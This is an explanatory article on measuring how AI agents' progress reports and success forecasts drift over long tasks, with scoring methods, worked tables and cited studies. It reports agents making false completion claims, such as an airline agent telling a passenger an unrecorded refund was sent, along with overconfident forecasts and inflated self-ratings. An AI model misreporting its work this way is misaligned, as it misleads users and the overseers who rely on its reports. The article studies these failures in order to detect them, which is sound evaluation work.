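# How AI agents' reports of their own progress drift over long tasks

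## What agents report about their progress and how the reports are scored

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It runs commands, edits files or updates a database, then reads the results and chooses its next action. Some agents now work for hours, during which a person or a program can ask how much of the task is finished and how likely the agent is to succeed. The answers can inform decisions about whether to let the agent continue, call in a human or accept the result. Research on these self-reports compares them with what the agent has achieved and studies how the gap changes during a run.

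A legal task from *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how the gap can matter. This benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, gave 17 models 46 long tasks to carry out from a command line, with a limit of 90 minutes. In the legal task, the agent acts as outside counsel on four matters, works through 70 stages and about 600 documents, and submits answers that a program grades. Seven models stopped with roughly 20 minutes left and between 80% and 87% of the credit, short of the 95% needed for the task to count as solved. They could as easily have given wrong answers as skipped stages, but either way they had time to check. The software around the model ended each run when the agent decided to stop, so all seven counted as failures.

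Li and colleagues found 14 of these nearly complete early stops, half of them from the one legal task. They account for few of the 660 unresolved runs, 518 of which ran out of time with the agent still working.

Customers usually lack the hidden grader that can catch an agent's false report in a benchmark. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a passenger a $686 refund has gone to their card, though the airline's database has no record of it. Advani calls this "false success". It is hard to spot because the conversation ends just as a successful one would, and the passenger has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive.

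### Models, harnesses and runs

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's model from its *harness*. The model is the trained network that produces text, and the harness is the software that supplies context, runs the tools and returns their results. An agent is the two together, so any test of an agent tests both. A *trajectory*, or run, is the full record of one attempt at a task. A *checkpoint* is a point in the run at which someone collects a report from the agent and records the true state of the task. The guide also distinguishes what the agent wrote from the outcome. For example, the trajectory may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

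The harness also decides when a run ends, often based on a signal from the model. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, found that 13 of 17 widely used agent frameworks work this way. The 17 were chosen for coverage, so the count doesn't estimate how common this is among frameworks in general. Some of the 13 stop when the model writes a fixed phrase, some when it calls a special "final answer" tool, and others when it replies without calling any tool. Wang and colleagues also read the source code of OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, and found that a text reply with no tool call sets the run's status to "finished", although the code has a separate status for an agent that is stuck. An agent that pauses halfway to comment on its work is therefore recorded as having completed the task.

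τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service problems, has a mode with no customer, in which the run ends when the agent calls a function named done(). In this mode, gpt-4.1 scored zero on 63 of 114 telecom tasks, and the newer gpt-5.5 scored zero on 30. In one run, the connection was still at 27.5 Mbps, although the task required 200. Wang and colleagues caution that a zero does not prove the agent made a false claim. The agent might also have called done() because it had given up.

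### Three kinds of report

A *current-progress report* states what the agent has already achieved, as a percentage, a stage or a list of satisfied requirements. Evaluators should compare it with *verified progress* at the same checkpoint, which they measure from the environment or from tests, independently of anything the agent says. This comparison requires an agreed list of what counts, because "70% done" has no clear meaning without one. In a harness for building web applications that Anthropic describes, the coding agent and a second, evaluating agent agree on what "done" means for each stretch of work before coding begins, and one stretch had 27 criteria. The percentage also depends on how the items are weighted. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* by default gives every subtask the same weight, so the last 15% of the credit may well take more than 15% of the effort.

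An *outcome forecast* is the agent's stated probability that the run will end in success. It is scored against the final result, regardless of the state of the work when the agent made the forecast. Scoring requires a fixed definition of success. Grok 4.5, the strongest model Li and colleagues tested, solved 28.3% of the tasks when success required at least 95% of the credit and 19.6% when it required full credit. The same forecasts would look almost nine points more optimistic under the stricter definition.

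A *completion claim* is an agent's statement that its task is finished, and whether it is true depends on the state of the world when the agent makes it. Agents sometimes claim completion too early and sometimes fail to recognise that they have finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as household robots in a simulator, where an agent told to turn on a lamp may do so and then keep moving about the house because it does not recognise that the task is over. The study scored the state of the house separately from the agent's final report. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, each reached the goal in about 40% of episodes, so scoring only the state of the house would rank them about equally. However, Doubao-Seed-1.8 both reached the goal and reported it correctly in 37.1% of all episodes, compared with 17.4% for InternVL3.5-38B.

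The rate of false success claims depends on whether it is measured against failed runs or all runs. Advani labelled 616 false successes among 9,876 customer-service runs, which is 36% of the failed runs but only 6% of all runs.

The three reports can differ in accuracy within a single run. Suppose a task has ten equally weighted requirements. Seven are met, and the other three depend on an outside service that usually refuses the connection, so only one in five runs that reach this point succeeds. True progress is then 70% and the best forecast of success is 20%. An agent that reports "70% done, 70% likely to succeed" is correct about its progress but overestimates its chance of success by 50 points. Another that reports "90% done, 20% likely to succeed" overstates its progress by 20 points, although its forecast is correct. Either agent would be wrong to claim that the task is finished.

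It would be easy to confuse progress on a task with the chance of solving it. Across *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Grok 4.5 earned an average of 51% of the credit but solved 28.3% of the tasks. A forecast equal to the credit earned would overstate the chance of success by about 23 percentage points, even if every progress figure were accurate.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected both forecasts and progress reports from eight models during the same runs in simulated homes. As the runs went on, the forecasts became more accurate while the progress reports became less accurate. A result about one kind of report is therefore weak evidence about the other.

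### Scoring forecasts on ten runs

A single run cannot show that a forecast of 20% was right, because the run could succeed or fail under that forecast. Forecasts therefore have to be scored over many runs. The table below illustrates this with ten invented runs, in which an agent gave a forecast at the same checkpoint each time. The squared error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The last two columns repeat the calculation with every forecast lowered by 20 percentage points.

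| Run | Forecast | Result | Squared error | Forecast minus 20 points | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | success | 0.0025 | 75% | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 95% | success | 0.0025 | 75% | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 95% | success | 0.0025 | 75% | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 95% | failure | 0.9025 | 75% | 0.5625 |
| 5 | 70% | success | 0.0900 | 50% | 0.2500 |
| 6 | 70% | failure | 0.4900 | 50% | 0.2500 |
| 7 | 45% | success | 0.3025 | 25% | 0.5625 |
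| 8 | 45% | failure | 0.2025 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| 9 | 45% | failure | 0.2025 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 45% | failure | 0.2025 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| Mean | 70% | 50% succeed | 0.24 | 50% | 0.20 |

*Overconfidence* is the amount by which the mean forecast exceeds the actual success rate. Here it is 70% minus 50%, or 20 points. Real gaps can be much larger. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs. They then asked a second agent built on the same model how likely each repair was to be correct. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average answer was 77%, but 22% of the repairs worked.

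*Calibration* is a stricter notion. It asks for agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies at every level, so that of all the runs with a forecast of 70%, about 70% succeed. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Yang and colleagues sort the reports into ten bins of equal width by stated confidence and compute

ECE = Σ p_b × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where p_b is the share of reports in bin b, acc(b) is the fraction of them that proved correct and conf(b) is their mean confidence. For outcome forecasts, "correct" means here that the run succeeded. The ten invented runs fill three bins. At 95% there are four runs and three succeed (75%). At 70% there are two and one succeeds (50%), and at 45% there are four and one succeeds (25%). Each bin is off by 0.20, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.20.

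The ECE equals the overconfidence in this example only because every bin errs in the same direction. Suppose an agent forecasts 90% on half its runs and 30% on the other half, and succeeds on 60% of each half. Its mean forecast equals its success rate of 60%, so its overconfidence is zero, but its ECE is 0.30.

An agent's ability to tell its good runs from its bad ones is called *discrimination*, which neither measure captures. It is commonly measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Random forecasts would score 0.5 on average. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 15 pairs, the forecasts are equal in 7, and the failure has the higher forecast in 3, so the AUROC is (15 + 7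 × 0.5) / 25 = 0.74.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared error between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. It depends on both calibration and ranking. The score in the table is 0.24. An agent that gave 50% on every run would score 0.25, so the overconfidence here has cancelled nearly all the benefit of a fairly good ranking.

Subtracting 20 percentage points from every forecast restores that benefit. The three forecast levels become 75%, 50% and 25%, which equal the observed success rates. The AUROC doesn't change because it depends only on the order of the runs, which stays the same.

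| | Original forecasts | Minus 20 points | 50% on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The last column shows why calibration scores can mislead. An agent that always reports the average success rate as its chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help in choosing between runs.

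Which property matters depends on the decision. Suppose a reviewer has time to check four of the ten runs. Using the original forecasts, the reviewer checks the four runs at 45% and finds three of the five failures. The corrected forecasts give the same result because the same four runs still rank lowest. If every forecast were 50%, the reviewer would have to pick runs at random and would find two failures on average. Now suppose a harness abandons any run whose forecast falls below 30%. With the original forecasts, it abandons none. With the corrected forecasts, it abandons four runs, three that would have failed and one that would have succeeded.

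Kaddour and colleagues found the same distinction in real data. When they told the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of asking it whether the repair was correct, its estimates fell. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by almost the same amount on repairs that worked (0.11) and repairs that did not (0.12), and its AUROC did not improve (0.58 before, 0.55 after). Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell more on bad repairs (0.16) than on good ones (0.08), and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Its discrimination appears to have improved, but with 100 tasks the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

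Small samples make these measures imprecise. If run 4 in the table had succeeded, overconfidence would have halved to 10 points and the AUROC would have risen from 0.74 to 0.88. Even with 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC of 0.58 ran from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes the chance level of 0.5.

The invented example is also too kind in one respect. The 20 points came from the results of the same ten runs, and nobody has those while a run is still going. Three practical questions follow for anyone who has to act on live reports:

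1. Is optimism greatest early in a run? If it is, a correction that fits halfway through will be too small at the start.
2. Can a model's past record supply the correction, or do new tasks differ too much from old ones?
3. Would an evaluation notice a run that goes well for most of its length and fails near the end? A pass-or-fail grade gives such a run the same zero as one that achieved nothing. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, 90 runs ended with at least 75% of the credit but less than the 95% needed to pass, against 50 that passed.

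## Collecting reports during a run and recording the true state

Answering any of these questions requires reports from checkpoints, each paired with the true state at that moment. The evaluator has to choose who reports, word the question and establish the true state without relying on the agent. A careless choice can make drift appear in the data even when the agent's accuracy has not changed.

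### Who reports

In the simplest arrangement, the acting agent reports alongside each action. In each round, Yang and colleagues' agent first reports on the task and then chooses what to do. It sees the current observation and the history of the run, including its own past reports. An agent that wrote "four requirements met, 95% sure" will read that line again before its next report, so it can repeat an early mistake. It may also rate its own work too favourably. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate the same work more favourably in the conversation where they produced it than in a fresh context, and that for code this made them worse at telling good patches from bad (AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn).

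The same agent can instead report in a separate call. The harness copies the history so far, adds a question, logs the answer and deletes the copy. The agent then continues from the original history, so its answers don't build up there, though it may still favour its own work when it reports. Each checkpoint needs an extra call over a history that keeps growing.

A third option is a second copy of the model that reads the trajectory from outside. Kaddour and colleagues used one at 25%, 50% and 75% of each coding run's steps. The copy could read files and search the code but not run anything, since running the tests might have revealed the answer. Percentages work only for finished runs. The total length of a live run is unknown, so its checkpoints have to fall at fixed numbers of steps or minutes.

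Reading another agent's work also biases a reviewer. One task in the same study was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. An agent that saw only the task and the existing code put the chance of success at 45%, because the exact name of the setting would be hard to know without an outside reference. A reviewer that saw the finished patch found the logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. Models favoured their own work less consistently. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than those from another model family, whereas Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

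A second copy gives an outside opinion, not a self-report. Its estimates may be more useful for supervision, but they should not go into the same average as the acting agent's.

### Three ways of asking, and two different questions

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of collecting confidence ratings from agents that answer questions by searching the web. In their main method, the agent enters its confidence, from 0 to 100, as the last field of each tool call. In the second, it writes the number between tags after its reasoning and before the call. In the third, the model gives the number in a separate call after each step, with the run so far in view. They tested all three on one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, using two sets of hard search questions, BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With every method and on both sets, confidence was a poor guide to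 the final result early in a run and a much better one near the end.

So the pattern does not seem to depend on where the number appears, but the methods also differ in what the number estimates. In the tool-call field, it is the chance that the next action will retrieve relevant information. In the other two methods, it is the chance that continuing along the current path will lead to the correct answer. An agent can be right to expect a useful search result in a run that is going to fail.

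This affects how any figure on overconfidence should be read. In the main experiments, mean confidence halfway through a run was 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. Some of that 46-point gap may be optimism about the outcome, but some may come from comparing an answer about the next search with the result of the whole run.

Even asking about the current path doesn't produce a forecast of the run's outcome, because the agent may change paths. Agents changed direction at least once in 87% of the BrowseComp runs. An agent in a dead end could reasonably give its current path a 20% chance of success and the whole run 60%. A better question specifies the result and the limits, such as "What is the probability, from 0 to 100, that this run will end with all ten requirements met in the 40 minutes left?" To answer it, the agent must be able to see how much time it has.

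The prompt's tone also affects stated confidence. In single-question tasks, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that cues about attitude in the prompt consistently raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the model's internal probabilities. Kaddour and colleagues' request to look for bugs lowered estimates. The wording should therefore stay the same at every checkpoint, because if the last prompt in a run is sterner than the first, the agent will appear to become less confident as it works.

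### Whether asking changes the work

Asking an agent about its progress can also change how it performs the task. The most direct evidence is from *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. Before each action, the model estimated its progress as a percentage and gave a short reason. A second call then received the estimate and chose the action. Over 256 tasks, success fell from 57.4% to 53.5% with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and from 42.8% to 36.3% with GPT-5.1.

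In one case, the agent treated a colour as already selected and put its progress at 80%, when the colour was merely available. It is easy to see how a false report of this kind could spoil the next action. But the content of the estimates may not be the main problem. In a control condition, Ma and colleagues substituted random percentages and had the model write a reason for each, and success again fell below the baseline. They also tried both conditions on three small models:

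| Model | Change in success with its own estimates | Change with random percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.8 points | +0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +3.9 points | +3.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −3.2 points | −3.9 points |

The two columns are close, which suggests that most of the effect came from adding the extra text, whatever number it contained. The changes are also small for a test of 256 tasks, where a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about three points.

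Progress estimates helped when the model was first given examples from finished runs, with progress labels it had written knowing how each run ended. Success rose to 59.6% for DeepSeek and 47.3% for GPT-5.1. The same examples with random percentages gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so part of the gain again came from something other than the labels.

Other studies found that asking agents to track their progress can help or hurt their performance. *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason* (Bishop, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that agents operating software through its screens completed up to 1.6 times as many tasks when they explicitly estimated the state of the task. Those agents also worked out which of their commands had taken effect, which is useful in itself, and the models were much older. In a test by Wang and colleagues, agents that had to attach a progress marker to their replies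 had a completion rate 13 percentage points lower than agents without one. But the harness also used the marker to decide when to stop, and 23% of the runs with markers ended because a marker was missing, so not all of the loss came from asking agents to report their progress.

Some developers want an agent's reports to affect the rest of the run. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) keep each confidence score and its explanation in the agent's history so that earlier doubts will influence later actions. A low score triggers a round of reflection before the agent acts. That may be a good way to build an agent, but the reports are no longer a neutral measurement because they change the run they are measuring.

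The same risk appears in conversations without tools. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that asking for a confidence score with each answer changed how well models held to their beliefs under persuasion, and the size of the change varied greatly between models. But *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found that removing the request for confidence did not change accuracy on single questions. One plausible reason is that a single question has no later turn in which the model reads its own report.

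The safest default for measurement is to request each report in a separate call and discard the answer. If the reports must stay in the history, some runs should omit them as a control. Detecting a drop from 50% to 45% between the two groups with the usual 80% power takes nearly 1,600 runs in each group, if the groups are independent. A small pilot can rule out only a very large drop.

### Establishing verified progress

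The best source of truth depends on what the environment records. Where a program can read the whole state, the evaluator can write the task as a set of requirements and check each one directly, as EmbodiedMonitor does with its simulated homes. These requirements should include only goals, not preparatory steps. For the task "put the key on the table", Yang and colleagues treat holding the key as a prerequisite and only its place on the table as a requirement. The evaluator must also hide the checks from the agent, or it could copy the answer.

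Replay works when the state can't be read at every moment but the environment behaves predictably. To find the true state at a checkpoint in τ²-bench, Wang and colleagues start a fresh copy of the environment, replay the conversation up to that point and read the result. They do this before looking at the agent's report. In StageIF, their scripted test, they fix the correct answer before the model replies. The database looks the same whether an agent is still gathering information or is ready to act, so replay can't show which is true, and they accept either report before the first action.

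The rules for reading the state can be wrong as well. In 20 of the telecom tasks, the agent has to transfer the customer to a human. An early version of Wang and colleagues' rule left out that requirement and marked these tasks as complete from the first turn, until an audit caught the error. An agent that truthfully reported that its work was unfinished would have been marked wrong. A useful precaution is to test the rules on an untouched task and a known solution, which they should mark as not started and fully complete.

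Milestones are a looser alternative. The evaluator lists intermediate results that a successful run should produce, such as a parsed data file or a working login page. Milestones suit tasks with an obvious order, but they penalise an agent that finds another route. Hidden tests avoid this problem because they check only what the software does. The evaluator can run them at each checkpoint on a copy of the files. They can still understate progress during a large change, when nearly finished code may fail every test because it does not yet compile.

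Some work, such as a literature review, leaves nothing that a program can check. People then have to judge each checkpoint, preferably without seeing the agent's report. The model's own judgement after the run can't replace theirs. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that progress has no objective truth in tasks with only a final grade. Their hindsight prompt tells the model whether the run succeeded and instructs it to start its progress estimates near 0, end near 100 after a success and generally not lower them along the way. Such labels can help train an agent, but they rise smoothly because the model was instructed to make them rise.

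### Counting items and losing them again

Even a perfect list of requirements doesn't determine how much each one counts. Suppose a task has ten items, where the first nine take equal effort and the last takes as much as the first nine combined.

| Items met | Progress by items | Progress by effort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 17% | 13 points |
| 6 | 60% | 33% | 27 points |
| 9 | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
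| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

An agent that measures progress by counting items will correctly report 90% after finishing the ninth of ten. If the evaluator measures effort instead, and the last item takes much of the effort, the agent will seem to exaggerate more and more, then become accurate again when it finishes. The agent reports the same way throughout, so the apparent drift comes entirely from the difference between the two measures.

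Progress is usually better measured in items than in effort, because the total effort becomes clear only at the end and differs between runs. The agent should have the list of items before it starts, and its reports are most informative when they name the items it believes are met. The evaluator can then see which item the agent got wrong, not just that it reported 70% when the true figure was 60%. The evaluator should ask about remaining effort separately, as a question about time. If the agent discovers more work during the run, the new items should go in a second list, because adding them to the first would lower verified progress even though the agent had lost nothing.

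Verified progress should fall when the agent breaks something that worked. If nine of the ten items are met at one checkpoint and a later edit breaks three of them, true progress drops from 90% to 60%. A score that keeps the highest level reached would stay at 90%. An agent that missed the damage and still reported 90% would then look accurate, and the error would be missing from the data when a supervisor most needed to know about it.

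The evaluator should therefore recheck every item at every checkpoint, except items that consist of performing an action. If a task includes leaving the television on and waving to someone, the evaluator has to keep checking the television, but the wave still counts after the robot lowers its arm.

### Restarting runs to find the true chance of success

An evaluator can check an outcome forecast by restarting the run many times from the same checkpoint, since a single result cannot show whether the forecast was right. The evaluator saves the files, databases, running programs and the agent's history, along with the time and steps remaining. The agent then continues from identical copies, with its usual random variation, and the share of continuations that succeed estimates its chance of success from that point. If the agent normally sees its past reports, the copies must include them.

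If the true chance is p, the standard error of an estimate from n restarts is √(p(1 − p)/n). The results for 20 restarts are below, with intervals calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Successes out of 20 | Estimated chance | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 7 points | 3% to 30% |
| 4 | 20% | 9 points | 8% to 42% |
| 10 | 50% | 11 points | 30% to 70% |
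| 16 | 80% | 9 points | 58% to 92% |

Ten successes are enough to reject a forecast of 90%, but not to determine whether 50% or 60% would have been a better forecast. Narrowing the confidence interval to about five percentage points on either side would take roughly 384 restarts from a single checkpoint.

Restarts are an inefficient way to estimate average overconfidence. An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 continuations could take 20 from each of 50 checkpoints, or one from each of 1,000 separate runs. When the chance of success is near 50%, the binomial standard error in the overall success rate is about 1.6 points under both plans. But the second plan covers far more tasks, so an unusual selection of tasks will distort its estimate less. Restarts are worth using to study particular moments, such as whether an agent's forecast drops after a mistake that actually lowered its chances.

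A version that uses fewer resources restarts the task from the beginning, which gives the true chance of success for checking a forecast made before any work. Li, Yu and colleagues ran every question eight times with each model. In one analysis, they classed questions with up to two successes as hard, three to five as medium, and six or more as easy. Eight runs can sort questions only roughly. A question with a true 50% chance of success would fall outside the medium group 29% of the time.

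Some runs cannot be restarted. Live websites change between attempts, and an agent that emails a customer should not send the same email 20 times. A simulated copy of the outside service avoids both problems, but the measured chance of success is then for runs in the simulation rather than with the real service.

### What to log

One row per checkpoint is enough, as long as it keeps the original reply. The entries below are invented.

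| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Task, model version, settings, harness version | Task 14, run 3 |
| Position | Steps and time used, time left | Step 40; 35 minutes used, 55 left |
| Reporter | Acting agent, separate call or second copy, and what it could see | Separate call, full history |
| Question | Exact wording, with a version number | Forecast, version 2 |
| Raw reply | The full text, unedited | "I'd say about 70%." |
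| Status | Valid, declined, omitted, acted instead, malformed or transport failure | Valid |
| Value | The number or list, blank unless the status is valid | 70% |
| Verified state | Items met, and how the evaluator checked | Items 1–6 and 8; tests on a copy |
| Restarts | Successes and attempts, if any | 9 of 20 |
| Ending | Final result, total length, reason for stopping (added after the run) | Failure; 88 steps; agent stopped |

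The status field separates missing reports from wrong ones. Most of its categories come from Wang and colleagues, who distinguish between an agent leaving out its report, calling a tool when it should be reporting, and writing a report that a program can't read. A transport failure means that no complete reply arrived, so it doesn't count against the model. A separate comparison with the verified state shows whether a valid report is correct.

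Researchers who don't keep an agent's raw replies can mistake a formatting problem for a failure of judgement. On τ²-bench, gpt-6-astra wrapped all its replies in the JSON data format, which Wang and colleagues' strict parser did not accept, so it scored 0% at every stage. When the researchers removed the wrapper and read the same replies again, the agent's mid-task reports were 100% correct.

A refusal is a separate case, and it can depend on how the question is asked. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examined 1,260 responses from six models about predicting risk in child-welfare cases, and asked the models how confident they were in their own work. In 331 instances, the model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but chose a confidence category when offered a list. An evaluator who had asked only for percentages might have concluded that these models had no view.

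Leaving missing reports out of the average can make an agent look more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 reports are due, of which 60 are correct, 20 are wrong and 20 never arrive. The agent is right in 75% of the reports it gives but in only 60% of the reports due. Both figures are worth publishing, along with the response rate (80% in this example) at each stage of the run. Otherwise, an agent that stops reporting when its work goes badly will seem to become more accurate as the work gets worse.

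Missing reports should be left blank, because filling them in causes a different error. For one of their comparisons, Ma and colleagues extend short runs to 15 steps by repeating the last valid estimate, which gives curves of equal length. In a study of drift, doing this would add reports that the agent never made. If a run stopped early after the agent reported "90% done", the data would show 90% at every later checkpoint.

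## Calculating drift and separating it from artefacts

With one row per checkpoint, an evaluator can average what the agents reported and what was true at that point. The bias at checkpoint t is the difference:

bias(t) = mean report at t − mean truth at t

Drift is the change in bias from one checkpoint to a later one:

drift(t₁, t₂) = bias(t₂) − bias(t₁)

A report of current progress is compared with verified progress at t. Outcome forecasts are compared with actual outcomes, whose mean is the success rate, so a positive bias means the agent is overconfident.

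The mean forecasts below come from coding runs by Kaddour and colleagues, in which a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the chance of success.

| Share of the run's steps | Mean forecast | Success rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.58 | 0.27 | +0.31 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.27 | +0.10 |
| 75% | 0.17 | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| Average of the three | 0.37 | 0.27 | +0.10 |

Anyone who saw only the last row would think the forecaster was mildly overconfident and might subtract 10 points from every forecast. The first forecasts would then still be 21 points too high, and the last ones would be 20 points too low.

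The drift from the first checkpoint to the last is −0.41. The same runs appear at all three checkpoints, so the success rate cancels out, and drift in outcome forecasts is the change in the mean forecast. An evaluator can calculate it before knowing how any run ended. The drift is also more certain than the bias, which depends on the success rate. With 100 tasks, a success rate of 27% has a standard error of 4.4 points, so a bias estimated at −10 points could actually be close to zero.

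### What a calibrated forecast does over time

Suppose an agent estimates its chance of success at 60% and is about to run a test that it thinks has a 50% chance of passing. It would raise its estimate to 90% after a pass and lower it to 30% after a failure. These two estimates must average 60%, because the current estimate is already the average over everything that might happen next. An agent that expected its next estimate to average 50% would have reason to report 50% now.

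In symbols, let H_t be everything the agent has seen by checkpoint t, Y the outcome of the run, and f_t = P(Y = 1 | H_t) the best possible forecast. Then

E[f_{t+1} | H_t] = E[P(Y = 1 | H_{t+1}) | H_t] = P(Y = 1 | H_t) = f_t

The second equality holds because H_{t+1} includes all of H_t. Statisticians call such a sequence of forecasts a *martingale*. The average forecast over all runs is therefore the same at every checkpoint and equals the success rate.

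The true chance of success still changes within a single run, ending higher in runs that succeed and lower in runs that fail. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, traced this chance in coding runs by restarting the agent from intermediate steps. It starts at the task's pass rate, p, and ends at 1 or 0, so a successful run gains 1 − p and a failed run loses p. On a task with a pass rate of 60%, successes gain 40 points and failures lose 60. Weighted by how often each occurs, the gains and losses are both 24 points, so the average change is zero.

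A graph of failed runs alone must slope downwards, however good the forecasts are. The curves that Shen and colleagues measured all come from failed runs and end at zero. A similar graph of an agent's stated forecasts would not measure drift unless it also included successful runs.

A flat average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale, because half the runs could predictably rise by 20 points while the other half fell by 20. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a study where the model Llama-3.1-8B answered a multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its average probabilities shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled, although the only new information was its own earlier answers. Repeated asking can apparently cause drift by itself, which is another reason to delete each answer after logging it.

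Forecasts can also be calibrated at every checkpoint without forming a martingale if the agent forgets. Suppose that after the test in the example, the harness trims the history and the agent returns to forecasting 60% on every run. Since 60% of the runs succeed, the agent is calibrated again, and its average forecast has not changed. But anyone who kept the old reports could predict that the 90% forecasts would fall and the 30% forecasts would rise.

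Percent complete should rise instead of staying flat, because it describes a quantity that grows as the agent works. These figures are invented:

| Checkpoint | Mean report | Mean verified progress | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% | +5 points |
| 2 | 60% | 45% | +15 points |
| 3 | 90% | 60% | +30 points |

The mean report rises by 60 points, of which 35 reflect real work and 25 are drift. A flat report would be accurate only if the work had stalled. By contrast, a question such as "What share of the requirements will this run have met when it ends?" has a fixed target, so a calibrated agent's average answer should stay flat, like an outcome forecast.

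### Comparing movement with uncertainty

The martingale property restricts each run's forecasts as well as their average. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned it into a test that needs only the sequence of forecasts, without any judgement about how the agent should have read the evidence. The test compares two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes:

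m = Σ (f_{t+1} − f_t)²

The uncertainty of a forecast is f(1 − f), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Uncertainty reduction, r, is the uncertainty of the first forecast minus that of the last. For any martingale the expected values of m and r are equal. The reason is a piece of algebra. Over a single step,

m − r = (2f_t − 1)(f_t − f_{t+1})

The agent's history fixes the first factor, and the second averages zero if the forecasts are a martingale.

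In the earlier example, a forecast of 60% moves to 90% or 30%, so movement is 0.09 either way. Uncertainty starts at 0.24 and becomes 0.09 or 0.21, which average 0.15, so the expected reduction is also 0.09. If the run continues until the result is certain, uncertainty falls from 0.24 to zero, and the total expected movement is 0.24.

Excess movement means that the agent keeps changing its forecast without becoming certain enough to match. Too little movement means that it becomes certain without changing its forecast enough along the way. Dividing mean movement by mean uncertainty reduction gives a ratio that evaluators can compare across datasets, with 1 as the ideal. In the working version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) found a ratio of about 1.2, or 20% too much movement, among more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events. They also suggest using the standard significance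 test only when total movement in the data is at least 3. A complete run that starts at 50% should produce movement of 0.25, so the test needs at least about a dozen such runs.

The test can miss drift, however. Its first factor, 2f_t − 1, changes sign at 50%, so a downward step counts as excess movement when it starts above 50% and as too little when it starts below. Suppose each of the Opus runs had followed the average path of 0.58, 0.37 and 0.17. Movement would be 0.084 and uncertainty reduction 0.103, for a ratio of 0.82. The first drop adds 0.034 to movement minus uncertainty reduction, and the second subtracts 0.052. A forecaster whose estimate falls 41 percentage points on every run would therefore appear to move slightly too little. The evaluator should look at the plain average first, then use the movement test to find problems the average cannot reveal.

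A related measure has the same weakness in a purer form. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a straight line to the change in a model's belief as a function of the belief it started from:

change in belief = β₁ × prior belief + β₀ + error

The score is the slope, β₁. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. A negative slope means that beliefs tend to swing back. If every forecast fell by 20 points regardless of its level, the slope would be zero and the score would miss the drift, which would all be in β₀.

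He et al. applied the score to models reasoning about future events, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model estimated a probability from each stage of the reasoning. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning, and on the forecasting questions, larger scores were associated with worse Brier scores. The average slope on those questions was 0.037, so a belief that began 50 points higher received an update about 2 points higher at each step. This difference is small but could add up over a long chain.

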